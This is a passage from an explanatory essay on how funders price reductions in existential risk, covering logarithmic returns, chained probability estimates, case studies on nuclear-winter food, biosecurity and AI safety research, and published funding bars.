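| Solving the problem removes 1,000 basis points | 1.4 | $3.5 million |
| A doubling solves the whole problem | 1.4 | $3.5 million |
| Funders have already spent only $50 million | 1.4 | $3.6 million |

A tenfold change in any input changes the price about tenfold. (The last figure is slightly higher because $5 million is a tenth of that small field, so returns diminish noticeably within the grant.) In practice, the most important input is therefore the one a funder is most likely to have badly wrong. For AI, the price would be $92 million using the superforecasters' median of 0.38% and $3.5 million using Ord's 10%, if solving the problem removed the whole risk and nothing else changed.

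The $500 million here is total spending to date. If a field's budget has grown by 10% a year for a long time, its total spending is roughly ten times its annual spending, so a funder who enters the annual figure by mistake makes the price look roughly ten times too low.

### Why logarithms?

In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt (2014) arrived at nearly the same formula without setting out to. He was studying research problems such as nuclear fusion, where nobody knows how much work a solution will take. In his model, researchers have spent z dollars on a problem without success, and an extra dollar adds k/z to the chance of success this year. If having the solution a year earlier is worth B, the extra dollar is worth **kB/z**. B corresponds to importance, 1/z to neglectedness and k to tractability.

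He then worked out what k depends on. Let p be the chance of success by the time total spending reaches some higher level, y. If success is equally likely in each doubling of spending along the way, then **k = p ÷ ln(y/z)**. Because of the logarithm, even a large error about difficulty changes the estimate relatively little. For fusion, Cotton-Barratt supposes annual spending of $5 billion, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time the field has used a hundred times today's resources. Because other funders keep contributing, a version of the formula based on annual spending applies, and it gives $22 of benefit per dollar. If fusion needed ten thousand times today's resources for the same chance of success, the figure would fall only to about $11.

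The benefit in this model comes from solving a problem sooner. This suits fusion better than some existential risks, because a method for controlling advanced AI has no value if it is found after the catastrophe.

Whole fields can show the same pattern. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) considers a field with many separate problems, ranging from trivial to very hard. If about as many problems cost $1 million to $2 million as cost $2 million to $4 million, and solving hard problems is no more valuable than solving easy ones, each doubling of spending produces about the same benefit. The argument also requires that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest.

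Logarithmic returns can be a decent approximation even when researchers don't tackle a field's problems in the ideal order. Cotton-Barratt simulated 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, with researchers working on all of them at once. The value of extra effort fell to about a quarter as total effort rose from 200 units to 1,000. Logarithmic returns would give a fall to a fifth.

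Real data roughly fit the rule of logarithmic returns. The number of new drugs approved in the United States each year stayed roughly constant while spending grew exponentially, as the rule predicts. Cotton-Barratt admits that exhausted opportunities may not fully explain this. He also expects returns to be higher than the rule predicts at the start of a field's life and lower near the end. Much work on existential risk is new, so the rule may underestimate what early funding achieves there. The rule can't hold all the way down to zero spending, where it would make the first dollar infinitely valuable.

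### How much can tractability vary?

Importance can differ between problems by a factor of thousands or millions, but logarithmic returns suggest that tractability usually differs by much less. If each doubling of resources solves 10% of a benchmark problem, it would solve only 1% of a problem ten times less tractable. Ten doublings, about a thousand times the original resources, would still solve only a tenth of that problem. Few problems that humanity could solve in principle seem that intractable. A problem ten times more tractable than the benchmark would be solved after a single doubling, and funders rarely find one that is also important and neglected. Most problems therefore fall within a hundredfold range of tractability, so lower tractability can't easily cancel the advantage of a danger thought to be 300 times larger than another.

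This holds only if people can make progress on the whole problem. The blog post *ITN 201* gives an example of how the rule of thumb can go wrong. Suppose a project would vaccinate 100 people, and someone redefines its goal to include another 100,000 people in a war zone whom nobody can reach. The importance of the goal rises about a thousandfold, while neglectedness stays about the same because hardly any money goes to the new group. If the analyst assumes that tractability can fall by a factor of a hundred at most, the project now looks ten times better, although an extra dollar would vaccinate the same people as before.

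Analysts can easily make the same mistake with broad goals in this field. *ITN 201* mentions preparation for an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI progress. An analyst could count the ideal use of all resources in space as part of the value of success, without any plan for achieving it. Analysts can avoid this by counting only the part of the problem that today's methods could affect. For instance, technical research on AI safety probably couldn't remove all the risk from AI, however much money it received.

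The three factors also have to use the same boundaries. If philanthropists account for the $500 million in the example, and companies and governments have spent another $1.5 billion on the same work, leaving out the larger sum makes the price look like $35 million per basis point when it is about $140 million.

### When returns follow another curve

Some work achieves nothing until spending passes a threshold. In early 2020, raising the world's budget for a COVID-19 vaccine from $1 million to $2 million would not have brought a vaccine to billions of people, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have made a great difference. At the other extreme, in work such as clearing rubbish, each dollar removes about as much as the last. For this kind of work, a funder can infer almost nothing about the value of the next dollar from past spending, unless the job is nearly finished.

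Other problems yield little benefit until the last step is done. Ninety-nine steps of a hundred-step proof are worth little if nobody finds the last one. Suppose that all 100 basis points in the example depend on one breakthrough, and that a funder knows it will take exactly $600 million in total and nobody else will contribute. An extra $5 million now would buy none of the basis points, while the final $5 million would buy all 100, at $50,000 each.

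Funders rarely know the cost so precisely. If the total could be anywhere from the $500 million already spent to $500 billion, with each doubling equally likely to bring the breakthrough, the extra $5 million has about a 0.14% chance of being decisive. The price is again $35 million per basis point, but the funder is buying a small chance of solving the whole problem instead of a small, certain piece of progress. Because the cost is uncertain, the expected value of spending rises along a logarithmic curve instead of jumping at a single threshold.

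Neglectedness can also mislead because it counts dollars whether or not they achieved anything. If nine-tenths of the $500 million went to hopeless projects, most of the good opportunities remain, and the price may be nearer $3.5 million than $35 million. A crowded problem can contain a neglected solution. Many organisations try to prevent nuclear war, but far fewer study how to feed people if smoke from burning cities blocks the sun and ruins harvests. Conversely, an empty field looks attractive to a newcomer who doesn't know that others tried the same approach and gave up.

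### Why not estimate the value directly?

Anyone who can fill in all three factors can already calculate what an extra dollar does, which raises the question of why the factors are needed. Critics of the framework point out that neglectedness is only one of many things that affect how much of a problem a dollar solves. Others include political opposition and the number of countries that have to cooperate. An analyst who can estimate the effect of a particular sum directly does not need to know the size of the whole problem or the total spent on it. Millett and Snyder-Beattie took this approach in their biosecurity model, calculating the cut in risk directly from the spending.

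Defenders reply that the separate factors are easier to estimate and check. Few people could say what $5 million would do for AI safety, but people might have a more stable opinion about what doubling the field would do. A colleague who disagrees can also see which input to challenge. Accountants can check the spending figure, and forecasters can argue about the risk. This is a reasonable defence of importance and neglectedness, but it doesn't help much with tractability, because estimating what a doubling would achieve requires nearly the same guess about cause and effect as estimating what $5 million would achieve.

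Multiplying separate estimates can also mislead when the factors are related. Suppose a funder thinks two cases are equally likely. In one, AI is very dangerous because it is hard to control, so solving the problem is worth 190 basis points but a doubling solves only 1% of it. In the other, solving the problem is worth 10 basis points and a doubling solves 19% of it. A doubling removes 1.9 basis points in either case, which costs about $180 million per basis point. Multiplying the averages, which are 100 basis points and 10% as in the original example, gives 10 basis points removed at $35 million each.

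The framework is most useful for comparing narrow, well-defined problems of a similar kind, such as malaria and diabetes. When a danger is vague or unfamiliar, the result may look precise but reflect little more than the analyst's prior opinion. A direct estimate can have the same fault, so a funder with time to do both can learn something by checking whether they agree.

### A problem's score is not a plan's score

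Funders rank problems to decide where to hire specialists and look for grants, but the grants themselves fund specific plans. The $35 million price is for a typical extra dollar in the field, and it assumes that people spend that dollar about as sensibly as the money before it. Individual plans can be better or worse than this, even when they address the same problem and so share its importance, tractability and neglectedness. One $5 million plan might have a 1% chance of removing 50 basis points of risk, which works out at $10 million per basis point. Another might have no credible way of reducing the risk.

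A funder can learn more about a plan by estimating each step between the grant and the reduction in risk. If that estimate already accounts for what other funders would have done, giving the plan extra credit because the problem is neglected counts the same advantage twice. Neglectedness is useful before the funder makes this estimate, as a clue that good plans might lack funding.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, keeps some of these judgments separate. Since January 2025, its reviewers have given most research proposals one score for importance and another for rigour and feasibility, each from 1 (best) to 9. They judge separately whether the team has the expertise and resources it needs. A weak study of a deadly disease can score well for importance and badly for feasibility, although the disease alone doesn't guarantee a good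 importance score, because reviewers are rating the proposal. They then give an overall score using their judgment rather than a formula. A feasibility score of 3 doesn't correspond to a fixed probability of success, so a funder who wants a price per basis point still has to estimate that probability.

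## How do funders estimate the chance that a particular plan works?

Nobody has a record of how often plans of this kind lower existential risk, so funders have to estimate the probability from things that are easier to judge. Some analysts multiply the chances of each step between a grant and a lower risk. Others estimate what a whole field has achieved and work out what one more person or dollar adds. A few count a more immediate result, such as years of useful research, without estimating how much it lowers existential risk.

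### Multiplying the steps

A theory of change is the chain of steps by which a grant is supposed to reduce risk. Suppose a team asks for $10 million to develop a safety test for AI systems, hoping regulators will require it. The funder writes down four estimates.

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| The team produces a test that works | 30% |
| Regulators adopt it, if it works | 20% |
| Regulators would not have adopted an equally good test anyway | 50% |
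| Cut in existential risk if all of this holds | 10 basis points |

**0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 basis points = 0.3 basis points**

The grant costs $10 million for 0.3 basis points, or about $33 million per basis point. It has only a 3% chance of making any difference.

Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps succeeded. The 20% is the chance that regulators adopt this test once it exists and works, which may be much higher than the chance that they adopt a test from a team that hasn't delivered yet. The chain also treats every step as pass or fail, so a test that half works, or that only one small country adopts, counts as a failure.

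If a colleague is half as optimistic about all four inputs, the expected cut falls to a sixteenth, about 0.019 basis points, and the price rises to about $530 million. Someone twice as optimistic as the original estimate on all four would get a cut of 4.8 basis points and a price of $2.1 million. These two estimates differ by a factor of four on each input and by a factor of 256 on the price, before allowing for the systematic errors that come with multiplying many guesses.

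Some of the inputs are easier to estimate than others. A funder can compare the first two probabilities with past cases, because research teams have often delivered or failed to deliver and regulators have often adopted or ignored technical standards. There are no such cases for the 10 basis points. That figure is a single guess that combines estimates of how dangerous AI would be without the test, what share of dangerous systems the test would catch, and whether developers would act on the result.

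### Food after a nuclear war

One such estimate concerns nuclear winter, the darkness and famine that smoke from burning cities could cause. In autumn 2022, Rethink Priorities looked at a series of pilot projects to test how fast people could scale up foods that would survive such a winter, including seaweed, greenhouse crops and protein extracted from leaves. The hope was that successful pilots would persuade governments to prepare good plans. After a war, those plans would shorten the famine and reduce fighting between hungry countries over what was left, making civilisation less likely to collapse.

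| Input | Estimate | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the pilots | $10 million to $100 million | A quick guess, roughly in line with specialists' figures |
| Existential risk from nuclear war this century | About 0.18% | Estimates of the chance of war and of nuclear winter, checked against Ord's 0.1% |
| Chance that the pilots lead to strong food plans | 15% to 60% | Intuition |
| Share of the risk that such plans remove, beyond what would have happened anyway | 5% to 30% | Intuition |

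The result was about $260 million per basis point, with a rough 70% interval from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion, a more than thousandfold difference.

Multiplying the midpoints of the table gives a cut in risk of about 1.2 basis points for $55 million, or $47 million per basis point, which differs from Rethink Priorities' answer. Rethink Priorities used software that draws a random value from each range, repeats the calculation many times and reports the spread of answers. The answers varied so much that the researcher ran the whole simulation eleven times, discarded runs that came out negative, and took the median. The most likely reason for the gap is that a few draws with a very probable or very deadly war raise the average risk to 0.18%, while in most draws the risk is lower and the pilots reduce it by less.

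The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which researches these foods, had rated its own work about a hundred times more favourably. Because both sides had written out their steps, the researcher could look for the source of the disagreement. ALLFED used a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes to estimate a 1% to 90% chance that a full-scale nuclear war leads to an existential catastrophe. Rethink Priorities estimated 0.12% to 2%. ALLFED was only about two to five times more optimistic about how much of the risk such projects could remove. Most of the dispute was therefore about how likely a nuclear war is to lead to an existential catastrophe, and a funder trying to settle it would learn more from research on what happens to societies after a famine than from another seaweed trial.

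The researcher, who had no background in the subject and spent 15 to 20 hours on the work, gave the calculation less weight than the fact that the pilots could help in several ways and had limited downsides. The conclusion was that somebody should probably run the pilots, but that Rethink Priorities shouldn't start a new organisation to do so. ALLFED and a university team were already working on the problem, and an earlier estimate for cheap, high-grade protective equipment had come out about ten times better. That tenfold difference is a weaker reason than it sounds, because both estimates had intervals spanning about three orders of magnitude.

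### A hundred years of better health systems

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) estimates the effect of a far larger plan, the $250 billion biosecurity programme mentioned earlier. It would bring human and animal health systems everywhere up to minimum international standards and keep them there for a century. The World Bank had estimated that reaching those standards would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year for five years and would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed the same 20% reduction in deaths from bioterrorism and biological warfare. They assumed the programme would reduce the risk of extinction by only 1%, because a pathogen capable of causing extinction would probably have been designed to defeat medical treatment.

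Their formula for the cost of saving a year of life is **C ÷ (N × L × R)**, where C is the cost of the programme, N is the number of such disasters expected in a century, L is the number of life-years lost in each, and R is the proportion of the risk that the programme removes. For extinction, N × R is the absolute reduction in risk, so C ÷ (N × R) is the cost per unit of risk removed.

| Basis for the risk estimate | Extinction risk per century | Cut bought by $250 billion | Price per basis point |
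|---|---|---|---|
| Survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes | 0.05% to 2% | 0.05 to 2 basis points | $5 trillion to $125 billion |
| Accidents and misuse in research on dangerous pathogens | 0.00016% to 0.008% | 0.00016 to 0.008 | $1,600 trillion to $31 trillion |
| Extrapolation from past wars and attacks | 0.005% to 0.014% | 0.005 to 0.014 | $50 trillion to $18 trillion |

The estimate in the middle row starts from an earlier risk assessment, which put the yearly chance that an accident in American research starts a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, multiplied it by four to include research in other countries, and assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end in an existential catastrophe, a number they call "somewhat arbitrary". For the bottom row, they used the finding that terrorist attacks with biological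 and chemical weapons become about three times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths. They extended that pattern to attacks that kill more than five billion people, did the same for wars with a slightly different ratio, and assumed that a tenth of such disasters would lead to extinction.

The careful estimates cover only the size of the danger, while the programme is assumed to reduce it by 1% in every case. If the programme instead cut extinction risk by 20%, the reduction assumed for ordinary pandemics, the lowest price in the table would fall from $125 billion to about $6 billion.

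Even that would look far worse than the food pilots, but the comparison understates the value of the health systems. They would also prevent many smaller epidemics, and the calculation assigns none of the cost to that benefit. Millett and Snyder-Beattie expected that there were cheaper ways to reduce the extreme risks. They noted that the office supporting the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year, but they did not estimate how much risk a larger office would remove.

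### Working down from a whole field

A single researcher might remove a few millionths of the risk, and few people can intuitively judge numbers that small, so some analysts start by estimating the effect of a whole field.

One of the microdoom models mentioned earlier takes this approach to AI safety. It assumes that a workforce of the ideal size, 100,000 people, would cut existential risk by 20 percentage points, and that progress rises with the logarithm of the number of workers. With 350 people already in the field, the effect of one more is:

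**0.2 × ln(351 ÷ 350) ÷ ln(100,000) ≈ 0.00005**

This is just under 50 microdooms, and the published figure is 49. The staffing figure dates from about 2023, and the other two inputs are guesses. The guess about the field's ideal size matters little, since raising it a hundredfold, to ten million people, lowers the result only to about 35 microdooms. The field's current size matters more. A September 2025 count found about 1,100 people, which lowers the result to about 16 microdooms.

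The same formula also implies that the first 350 people have already cut existential risk by about ten percentage points, half of what 100,000 people could achieve. Anyone who finds that hard to believe has reason to doubt the figure of 49 microdooms too.

Sempere puts the total effect in plain view. He estimates that the AI safety community has so far removed between 0.01 and 2 percentage points of existential risk, so his most optimistic figure is a fifth of what the microdoom model implies. He then divides the community's cost by its effect:

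**price per basis point = people × yearly cost of each × years worked ÷ basis points removed**

Sempere assumed that 300 to 10,000 people had worked for an average of three to seven years, at $70,000 to $150,000 a year each. His estimate of the cost runs from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point of risk reduced, with a median of about $27 million. He based the number of people on a 2022 count by 80,000 Hours of 100 to 800 full-time workers, and raised the range because the field had grown since then and some relevant research goes by other names. He had no such source for the total effect, but felt sure it was less than 5 percentage points and settled on 2 as a reasonable upper limit. SoGive doubted all four inputs. It suspected that the effect could be larger, the community smaller, and careers much shorter, all of which would lower the cost per basis point, but also that each person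 could cost more.

The average price in the same simulation is about $94 billion per basis point, roughly 3,500 times the median, because a few draws have almost no effect on risk and so have enormous prices. Suppose $10 million is equally likely to buy one basis point or a thousandth of one. The two prices are $10 million and $10 billion per basis point, which average about $5 billion. But the funder can expect to get about half a basis point for its $10 million, which is a price of about $20 million per basis point. A funder that wants to remove as much risk as possible should therefore average the risk removed per dollar. In Sempere's simulation, that gives about $7.4 million per basis point, which is below the median.

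Another weakness of dividing a field's achievements by its headcount or budget is that it gives an average effect, while a newcomer needs to know the marginal effect, as a reader of Jordan Taylor's 2022 post *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* pointed out. A community of 500 seems to have much more than half the chance of success of a community of 1,000. In the microdoom model, the first 350 people average about 290 microdooms each, nearly six times as much as the next recruit adds. Sempere's price is also an average, so new money would achieve less per dollar than that average unless funders spent it better than usual. He thinks they could, for example by funding MATS, a training programme that pairs talented newcomers with experienced researchers. He expects MATS to do at least as well per dollar as the community as a whole.

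The 2026 post *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* avoids the problem by assuming that each doubling of the field's cumulative research removes 5% of the risk from AI. In its model, a new graduate has 3.6 years to work before advanced AI arrives and adds 1.7 years of an average researcher's output to a total of about 15,000 years. The post also assumes a 30% chance that nobody equally good would have taken the job, and an AI risk of 0.75%. With these inputs, a career is worth a few hundredths of a microdoom, over a thousand times less than the 49 above.

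Some of that difference comes from a mistake. The author attributed the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, but in May 2026 one of its members replied that the group's estimate was 25%. Using 25% would multiply the result by 33. The 5% per doubling has no firmer basis than the original risk figure. It comes from a range suggested in an online comment, and the author admits making up a number because no one has measured this.

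In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that the value Americans put on their own safety implies paying $100,000 per person to avoid a 1% risk of death. In most of the scenarios he considers, this justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk, even if future generations count for nothing. The conclusion depends on how much risk the spending removes, and a reader asked what the paper assumed about this in a discussion under the post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude). Jones's model can support a larger budget if the spending reduces risk, but funders still have to find out whether a particular plan would do so.

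### Counting research years

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that tries to bring more researchers into the field, measures its programmes in quality-adjusted research years rather than in risk reduced. One such year is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a machine learning research scientist of average ability who is at peak productivity. The work has to be on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them.

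The model weights work by who does it and by its topic. An hour from a professor counts as much as ten from a scientist, and an hour from an engineer or a PhD student counts a tenth as much as a scientist's. Research on trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in an AI system, counts ten times as much as research on adversarial robustness. For each year of a participant's career, the model multiplies these weights by each other and by the chance that the person is still in AI, then adds up the years. The benefit is the total with the programme minus the total without it.

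In a simple example from the Center for AI Safety, a $100,000 event reaches 100 researchers whose work would otherwise have no bearing on safety. For the next 60 years, their research is 1% as relevant to safety as research on adversarial robustness. Each person contributes 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 research years, so the event produces 60 research years, or 600 per million dollars. Below are the Center's estimates for actual programmes and for paying a very able researcher to work on trojans.

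| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for secondary-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Group at a leading university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Stipends for undergraduate research | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
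| Workshop at NeurIPS, a major AI conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Pay a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Pay a research scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

The social event ranks far ahead because it cost about $15 per guest and many guests were professors. Its benefit is a very slight shift in their research over many years, too small to notice in most careers. Without that shift, nearly all of the 150 research years disappear. The Center also warns that social events don't scale well, so a funder couldn't gain 29,000 research years by spending $1 million on 190 parties at the same conference.

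The estimates for student programmes depend heavily on when the research happens. In the models, research done a year from now is worth 20% less than research done today, because people who enter a small, growing field early can influence everyone who joins later. At that rate, one research year now is worth six in eight years' time, which is about when a third-year undergraduate would finish a PhD. Some people think instead that safety research will be more useful once researchers can study more advanced systems. If its value grew by 20% a year, one research year now would be worth only 0.23 of a year in eight years' time. Changing that assumption makes research eight years away 26 times more valuable relative to research today. For the Atlas Fellowship, whose participants were still at school, the adjustments for time, productivity and people leaving the field cut the estimate from 340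 research years per million dollars to 4.7. The adjustments reduced the estimates for professional programmes much less, by a factor of about 14.

Readers of the estimates mostly questioned the weights. One asked how paying one scientist for one year could produce 84 research years. The answer was that in the model, the scientist is ten times as able as average and works on a topic ten times as relevant, and the result is then reduced slightly to account for time. Another reader couldn't find the tenfold ability in the published code, where every ability setting seemed to equal one. A third asked which inputs came from evidence the programmes had gathered, such as feedback surveys, and which from the Center's own opinions. The Center had based its default inputs on surveys of practitioners and its staff's expertise, and it says most of the assumptions began as quick guesses that were then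 adjusted ad hoc. It had not discussed the Atlas figures with that programme's main organisers, and the model leaves out Atlas's aims other than technical research.

The Center for AI Safety acknowledges a more basic limit of the unit, which is that it gives no value to work by politicians, lobbyists or military leaders. To compare a student programme with a campaign for a new law, a funder needs to estimate how much risk a research year removes. If a thousand research years remove one basis point, the undergraduate stipends cost about $3 million per basis point. If it takes a hundred thousand, they cost about $290 million. But this estimate doesn't affect the ranking of the programmes in the table, so a funder choosing only among them doesn't need it.

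### Choosing a method

| Method | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying the steps | Comparing versions of one plan and finding its weakest step | The last step, from a successful project to lower risk, is nearly always a guess |
| Working down from the field | Checking whether a claim about one grant is believable | Gives every grant in the field the same value, and often an average one |
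| Counting research years | Ranking similar programmes and tracking them over time | Needs an exchange rate before it says anything about risk |

Only the chain of steps describes a plan in enough detail to show how to improve it. In the invented $10 million grant, suppose another $1 million would pay for people who know how regulators work, raising the chance of adoption from 20% to 40%. The expected cut in risk would double to 0.6 basis points, and the cost per basis point would fall from $33 million to about $18 million. The extra spending would lower the cost per basis point even if the estimate of 10 basis points at the end of the chain were wrong, because both versions of the plan share that last step.

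Funders can catch errors in a chain of estimates by comparing its result with an estimate for the whole field. Suppose a chain implies that one $10 million AI safety grant would reduce existential risk by an expected 10 basis points. That is a twentieth of the most that Sempere thinks the entire community has achieved so far, so a funder should look for a mistake before making the grant. For steps that rest on judgment, Sempere suggests asking several people to write down their own numbers and reasons, read each other's, and then revise.

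Funders can update their estimates for the early steps as results come in. If the team in the example produces a working test, the 30% becomes 100%, and the expected cut in risk rises from 0.3 basis points to 1. If regulators then adopt the test, it rises to 5. A funder can use these updates to decide whether to renew the grant, and over many grants it can learn whether its estimates of delivery and adoption tend to be too high. But the remaining estimates, 50% and 10 basis points, stay as uncertain as before.

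## What price should a funder accept for a reduction in risk?

The invented safety test in the previous section costs about $33 million per basis point. To decide whether that is a good buy, a funder needs a funding bar, the lowest cost-effectiveness at which it will still make a grant. People usually state the bar as the most they would pay to reduce risk by one basis point. Published figures run from about $5 million to $20 billion, partly because they are answers to different questions.

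### Three meanings of a price

Sempere separates three things that "dollars per basis point" can mean.

| Question | Calculation | Price per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| What are the lives saved worth? | 800,000 present lives × 40 years each × $50,000 to $100,000 per year | $1.6 trillion to $3.2 trillion |
| What price would match the best health charities? | 800,000 present lives × $5,000 per life | $4 billion |
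| What do the cheapest available reductions cost? | Cost of the best unfunded plans ÷ risk they remove | Depends on the plans |

The values of a year and of a life are Sempere's, and the 40 years is a round number for illustration. Counting future people raises the first two prices but not the third. With Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, the price that matches health charities becomes $5 quadrillion, about fifty times the world's annual economic output, so no plan would ever be rejected as too expensive.

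Sempere suspects that confusion between these questions has led people to overvalue projects meant to help the long-term future. He illustrates the mistake with headphones. He once estimated that a good pair was worth $6,000 to $100,000 to him in productivity and mental health, and he would pay $6,000 if he had to. But excellent headphones cost less than $500, so paying $6,000 would waste most of the money.

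Suppose a funder with $100 million is willing to pay up to $4 billion per basis point of risk reduction. One plan reduces risk at $20 million per basis point and another at $2 billion, and either could use the whole budget. Both are within the funder's limit, but the cheaper plan would remove five basis points and the other a twentieth of one. A funder that backs whichever plan applies first could give up nearly five basis points, or about four million present lives in expectation. Putting a value on a life doesn't help the funder choose between the plans, because both protect the same people.

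The health-charity price is useful to a donor who would also consider giving to global health. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* estimates that existential-risk work at the usual funding bar of $100 million to $1 billion per basis point of risk reduction saves a present life for $125 to $1,250, compared with $4,500 for health charities of the kind GiveWell recommends. On these numbers, a donor could prefer to fund existential-risk reduction without counting future people, although the estimates for existential-risk work are far more speculative.

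### How a budget sets the bar

A funder with a fixed budget should buy the cheapest reductions in risk first and continue until the money runs out. The price of the last reduction it can afford is the highest price it should accept. The list below is an invented example of everything a funder could support this year.

| Plan | Cost | Risk removed | Price per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 million | 4 basis points | $5 million |
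| B | $30 million | 2 | $15 million |
| C | $50 million | 1 | $50 million |
| D | $100 million | 0.5 | $200 million |

With $100 million, the funder pays for A, B and C, and its bar is $50 million per basis point. With $50 million, it would stop after B, and its bar would be $15 million per basis point. With $200 million, it could also afford D, and its bar would be $200 million per basis point. If another donor paid for A, the funder could put $20 million towards more expensive work.

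New opportunities have the opposite effect. If a new plan would remove 2.5 basis points of risk for $50 million, the funder should drop C and support that plan instead. The funder's bar then falls to $20 million per basis point, and the same budget removes 8.5 basis points instead of 7.

A change in the estimated risk affects which grants a funder makes when it affects some plans more than others. If every risk doubled and each plan still removed the same share of it, the price of a given reduction in risk would halve for every plan. The highest price the funder would accept would also halve, so the funder would make the same grants. If only the risk from AI doubled, AI plans would become cheaper relative to the rest, and a pandemic plan that used to qualify for funding might no longer do so.

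### Published bars

Real funders can't see the whole list of plans, so they have to guess the highest price they should accept for a reduction in risk. Linchuan Zhang asked readers of an online forum for their figures and gave his own in November 2021. Kirsten Horton was among those who replied. Grilo later collected six estimates in *Longterm cost-effectiveness of Founders Pledge's Climate Change Fund*, including one from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Wiblin and Harris (2021) had interviewed her for 80,000 Hours in *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*.

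| Source | Date | Price per basis point | Question answered | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2021 | $20 billion | What a very large budget could still buy, compared with global health | Conservative estimate for one kind of pandemic research |
| Zhang | 2021 | $100 million to $1 billion | What the cheapest available reductions cost | Gut feeling about the pool of grants |
| Horton | 2021 | $3.5 billion | What would match health charities | Value of saving people now alive |
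| Grilo | 2022 | $460 million | What the cheapest available reductions cost, in most cases | Median of six people's bars |
| Rethink Priorities | Before 2026 | $133 million to $333 million | None, since these are illustrative inputs | Default settings of a model that compares causes |
| Sempere, lower bound | 2026 | $5.4 million | What a funder should always be willing to pay | Available money ÷ total risk |
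| Sempere, upper bound | 2026 | $3 billion | What a funder should never exceed | Largest conceivable programme ÷ total risk |

Cotra's original figure was $200 trillion per world saved, which is $20 billion per basis point, or one ten-thousandth of a world. The figure was for research to speed up the response to new pathogens, and Open Philanthropy meant it to be conservative. Sempere points out that it seems to have been meant for finding spending that would beat global development work, not for setting a price for choosing among existential risk grants. At that price, saving a present life costs $25,000, five times what a health charity spends to save one, so the spending beats global development work only if the funder gives weight to future people.

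Cotra's figure is an answer to a different question, so it doesn't belong in a median of bars for current grants. Leaving it out lowers the median from $460 million to $300 million, based on the other five figures. Neither median deserves much trust, because there are so few answers and at least some of them are based on gut feeling.

The Rethink Priorities row comes from a model in which, by default, spending $8 billion to $20 billion cuts existential risk by 0.6%. Sempere converts this to between $1.6 million and $4 million per basis point. But if 0.6% means 0.6 percentage points, or 60 basis points, the price is $133 million to $333 million per basis point. If it means a relative cut, the price is higher.

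Sempere derives his lower bound by imagining that everyone who funds this work spends all their money and brings existential risk to zero. He puts the money at $3 billion to $15 billion and the risk at 7% to 30% over roughly the next century. Dividing the midpoints, $9 billion by 1,850 basis points, gives about $4.9 million per basis point. His simulation gives a mean of $5.4 million and a range of $1.5 million to $13.2 million. If every remaining basis point cost that much or less, the money would be enough to eliminate the risk. A funder whose only aim is to reduce existential risk therefore has no reason to turn down a plan at this price.

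The bound depends on both the money available and the size of the risk. If the available money has doubled since Sempere made his estimate, the bound doubles too. The bound is also higher for someone who thinks the risk is smaller. At the superforecasters' estimate of a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, $9 billion spread over 100 basis points is $90 million per basis point.

For the upper bound, Sempere imagines a "mega Manhattan project" that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years, at $20,000 to $200,000 a year each, and eliminates a 100% risk. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 32 million people, 16 years and $63,000, which gives a total of $32 trillion, or $3.2 billion for each of the 10,000 basis points, close to his median. He admits that a limit on what humanity could mobilise doesn't logically bind a small donor who cares more about the future. Still, he treats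 a higher cost per basis point as a sign of gross inefficiency, because a plan at that cost would be too expensive to solve the problem even with the whole world's support.

Sempere places technical AI safety research between these bounds, with the median of $27 million per basis point described earlier. It serves as a benchmark, much as GiveWell compares other health and development charities with GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households. Such a benchmark must be able to absorb more money without becoming much less effective. He rejected the Long-Term Future Fund as a benchmark because its returns diminish fairly steeply and the value of its grants could vary a hundredfold between years. Even AI safety research would stop being a benchmark if a new billionaire paid for all the plausible projects.

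The hypothetical safety test, at $33 million, narrowly fails Sempere's AI safety benchmark but easily passes Zhang's bar. A slightly more or less optimistic colleague's estimates could change that price by a factor of sixteen, so a funder should treat the test as close to the benchmark and examine the inputs more closely.

### A bar applied to a climate fund

Grilo used the six bars to judge a fund run by Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises its members on giving. He put the existential risk from climate change at one basis point, the geometric mean of Ord's 0.1% and another researcher's 0.001%. If emissions between 2020 and 2100 total 3.76 trillion tonnes, removing a trillion tonnes would cut the risk by about 0.27 basis points. The head of the fund's climate team guessed that removing a tonne costs between a hundredth of a cent and $10. The average over that range is 2,340 tonnes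 removed per dollar, which puts the fund's price at about $1.6 billion per basis point, more than three times the median bar.

Even that price is too favourable. At 2,340 tonnes per dollar, $1 billion would remove more than 60% of all the emissions in the model. Grilo notes that the figure is 7,000 times better than an estimate for planting forests. A few very optimistic draws raise the average, and the median result is only about 0.006 basis points per billion dollars, or $160 billion per basis point.

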